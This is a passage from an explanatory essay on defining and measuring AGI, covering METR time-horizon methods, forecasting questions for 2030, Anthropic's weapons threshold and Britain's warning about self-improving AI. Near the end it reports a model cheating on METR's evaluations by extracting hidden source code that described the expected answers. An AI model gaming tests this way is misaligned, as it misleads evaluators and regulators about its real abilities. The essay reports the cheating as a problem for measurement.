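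Most definitions of AGI leave out speed and the number of copies, although both affect what AI can do to the world. A million copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do as many hours of work as 42 million people with 40-hour weeks. But a definition with a long list of requirements brings back the problem of jaggedness, because an AI might meet some of them and not others. For example, it might prove theorems at the level Amodei describes and still be unable to manage a project for a week.

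Toner thinks superintelligence is so far beyond current AI that a vague definition does little harm for now. The term also reminds people that progress need not stop at the human level. One of her readers was less hopeful, having already seen misleading definitions. The definition of "artificial superintelligence" in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, for example, is close to many definitions of AGI.

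Morris and colleagues replace a single AGI threshold with a scale of levels. They rate performance separately from generality, so the chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only "Emerging". A further scale describes autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. These distinctions are more useful for describing a system than for predicting its effects, since no specific economic change follows when AI passes the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

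Economic growth has the clearest definition of the seven, but it comes late and can miss important changes, such as labour ceasing to be the bottleneck. Toner notes that some of the people who have thought most about advanced AI expect huge transformations that might not show up in economic statistics. She finds energy use a more helpful indicator.

### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon measures what AI can do by how long the same work takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The curve has this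 form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of success.

The same curve gives horizons for higher reliability. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizons are 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies that b is about 0.6. If the curve holds for short tasks too, the horizon at 95 per cent would be only about five minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99 per cent reliability, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

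The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, so it does not have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

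The human completion times also come from people new to the project. An employee who already knows the software might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so METR compares its results with the work of a new recruit or a freelancer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how the estimates changed in January, when METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks |
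|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

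The choice of tasks affects both the horizon and its growth. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the AI models had not changed. Errors in measurements of how long people take on the tasks seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats those times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. A forecaster can therefore trust the growth rate more than the current horizon, and a law that took effect at a horizon of exactly 40 hours would depend on the less reliable measure.

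Steady doubling of time horizons also doesn't mean that AI's abilities grow steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

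Cotra used time horizons for a forecast in early 2026, when the longest was about five hours. The past trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she chose a median of 24 hours in case progress had accelerated. She soon thought this was too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast but comes from different tasks, so it can't properly settle it.

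### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. By May 2026, METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured on its older set of tasks. That set had 31 tasks that were expected to take people eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates.

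Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours apiece would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

Much important work also has no answer that software can check. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI was improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon in programming is weak evidence of how well AI can choose what to research.

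Horizons in real work may be far shorter than those based on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80 per cent reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. He found that, for the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the method, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's general index instead of using direct measurements. But METR itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs and that AI does worse on messy ones.

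### From a test to a safeguard

Company safety policies set thresholds for several dangerous abilities, rather than one general threshold, and link each to particular safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when AI could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude without its usual restrictions. Experts gave the plans an average score of 25 per cent without Claude and 63 per cent with it.

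Together with other tests, this left Anthropic unable to rule out that Claude had crossed the threshold, which was enough under the company's policy to require stronger protection. It did not prove that Claude had crossed it, because someone with a good plan may still fail to build a working weapon. Anthropic added programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological and chemical information as Claude writes it. It also made the model harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic applied the same level of protection to later models, including Claude Opus 4.5.

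Under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, someone had to establish that AGI had arrived. Under Anthropic's policy, uncertainty leads to more protection instead of a dispute, because the test is whether the company can show that a specific danger has not arrived. A false alarm also does only moderate harm, since some biologists can't get answers to legitimate questions but nobody loses a licence worth billions of dollars.

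The main weakness is that Anthropic writes the policy, chooses the tests and can change either. The method also works better for weapons than for the pace of AI research. Nobody can find out in a two-day trial whether AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, and METR needed 11 weeks to produce an estimate that didn't settle the question.

### Britain's appeal about self-improving AI

When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international action on 30 November 2026, he warned of a "tipping point" at which AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He called this "Recursive Self Improvement". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention AGI.

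Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

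Naming self-improvement shows governments where they should look. An official told that AGI is near might study the job market, while one told that AI may soon develop itself would ask AI companies how much of their research AI does. Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis questions of this kind two days before the announcement. The warning also explains why human oversight might fail. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

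The appeal is not yet a rule, and the new phrase shares some of AGI's vagueness. Burnham spoke of AI development with "little or no" human involvement, but "little" could describe a company where AI leads half of the research or one where it leads nearly all. This does no harm for now, because the guardrails would be sensible both before and after the tipping point. Countries can require incident reports, for example, without agreeing when self-improvement begins. But if the compact required companies to stop at that point, its members would need a way to measure it and someone to apply the measure. The institute planned to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting.

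### "AGI by 2030" in five questions

A forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 leaves most officials unsure what to do. The table splits that forecast into five questions that different officials could use. The deadline for each event is the end of 2030.

| Subject | What settles the question as "yes" | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | An outside evaluator with access to a leading company's records estimates that AI has made its progress at least five times as fast as before October 2025 | Whether to put inspectors inside AI companies |
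| Digital work | Human judges accept one AI system's work on at least 120 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index | Whether colleges should redesign courses for digital professions |
| Unemployment | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports an average rate above 8 per cent for a calendar year | Whether to prepare income support that starts automatically |
| Biological weapons | A government institute's trial finds that novices complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory exercise with AI as with the internet alone | Whether to make DNA suppliers check every buyer |
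| Growth | The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reports growth above 5 per cent in two consecutive years | Whether to plan for much higher tax revenue |

Each threshold should be high enough that today's AI doesn't already meet it, but low enough that reaching it still leaves time to act. AI completed 15.8 per cent of the Remote Labor Index projects acceptably in July 2026, so 50 per cent would be a large change but would not mean the end of freelance work. Economic growth above 5 per cent for two years in a row would also be unusual, since the United States last had it in 1972 and 1973.

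The unemployment question suits the decision because people who lose their jobs need income whatever the cause, so nobody has to prove that AI caused the job losses. It would be a seriously flawed measure of AI's abilities, because a financial crisis could also raise unemployment.

The questions also need a rule for missing evidence. If no government runs the laboratory trial, a strict reading would settle the biological question as "no", even if AI had become very dangerous. The criteria could cancel the question unless at least one suitable trial takes place in 2029 or 2030. The research question needs the same rule because AI companies may refuse to open their records.

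Forecasts on separate questions can reveal disagreements that a single AGI date hides. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. The first gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will complete half of the freelance projects, but only a 5 per cent chance of rapid growth. The second expects companies to keep their best AI for their own research, and gives 70 per cent to the research question but 25 per cent to the freelance projects. A college that heard only their AGI forecasts would not know that they disagreed about its students' future.

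An official also needs to know how likely an event must be before preparation is worthwhile. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the event has probability p, it is worth preparing when:

p > C/L

Suppose a system of automatic income support costs $1 billion to set up and would prevent $20 billion of harm if unemployment rose above 8 per cent. The system is worth setting up if the chance of unemployment rising that high exceeds 5 per cent. An official can make this decision without knowing the year in which high unemployment becomes more likely than not, which is the kind of date that AGI forecasts usually provide.

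### What a replacement would cost

AI companies can train their models to do well on whatever people measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, and software can check the answers, which makes training easier. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without this advantage. A government that tracked only those three measures could overestimate how fast AI was improving at everything else.

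A model can also raise its score by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. If a legal duty applied above a certain time horizon, a company and its regulator could argue about cheating much as Microsoft and OpenAI might have argued about AGI.

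Precise questions can also miss important effects of AI. Narayanan told Cotra that clear yes-or-no answers have advantages but lead forecasters to ask "really, really narrow questions". All five questions about 2030 could resolve as "no" even if AI had transformed warfare or persuaded millions of people to vote differently. Narayanan proposes testing whole worldviews against many indicators instead. This would catch more surprises, but two judges with different views might each feel vindicated by the same indicators.

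Narayanan does not think vagueness is an excuse for avoiding measurement. When he and Cotra discussed what should justify government intervention, he wanted its supporters to propose something observable that changes gradually and relates to the real world. For cybersecurity, he suggested contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one run by the US military's research agency that finished in 2016. Repeated contests could show whether attackers were gaining an advantage, which a test of one model's hacking skill can't show.

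Technical language has a different drawback, in that people may not care about it. Cotra complains that "bloodless phrases like 'cognitive tasks' and 'virtually all'" bore listeners and let them imagine very different things. She recommends describing in detail the consequence that made a milestone worth forecasting. Toner follows this advice with examples such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, so after four years of such growth they would be using energy faster than sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

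An image like that shows how extreme some people's expectations are, but most decisions about AI would be long past by the time anyone observed it. The dull question about unemployment is more useful to an official who has to write a budget for 2028. The vivid milestones are more useful for finding out whether two people who both say "AGI" expect remotely similar futures.

New terms can also become as unclear as old ones. Toner recalls that after ChatGPT appeared, people began to speak of "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which was supposed to mean something completely different from artificial general intelligence. A company could likewise announce "automated AI research" and mean that AI has doubled the pace of research, that it does ten times as much research work as people do, or that no human takes part.

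Written criteria slow this process only if people repeat them accurately. Even the Forecasting Research Institute set a different standard when it restated its own definition of AGI in a footnote. "Time horizon" also has a precise definition, but METR still has to explain on its website that the figure does not measure how long an AI can work alone.
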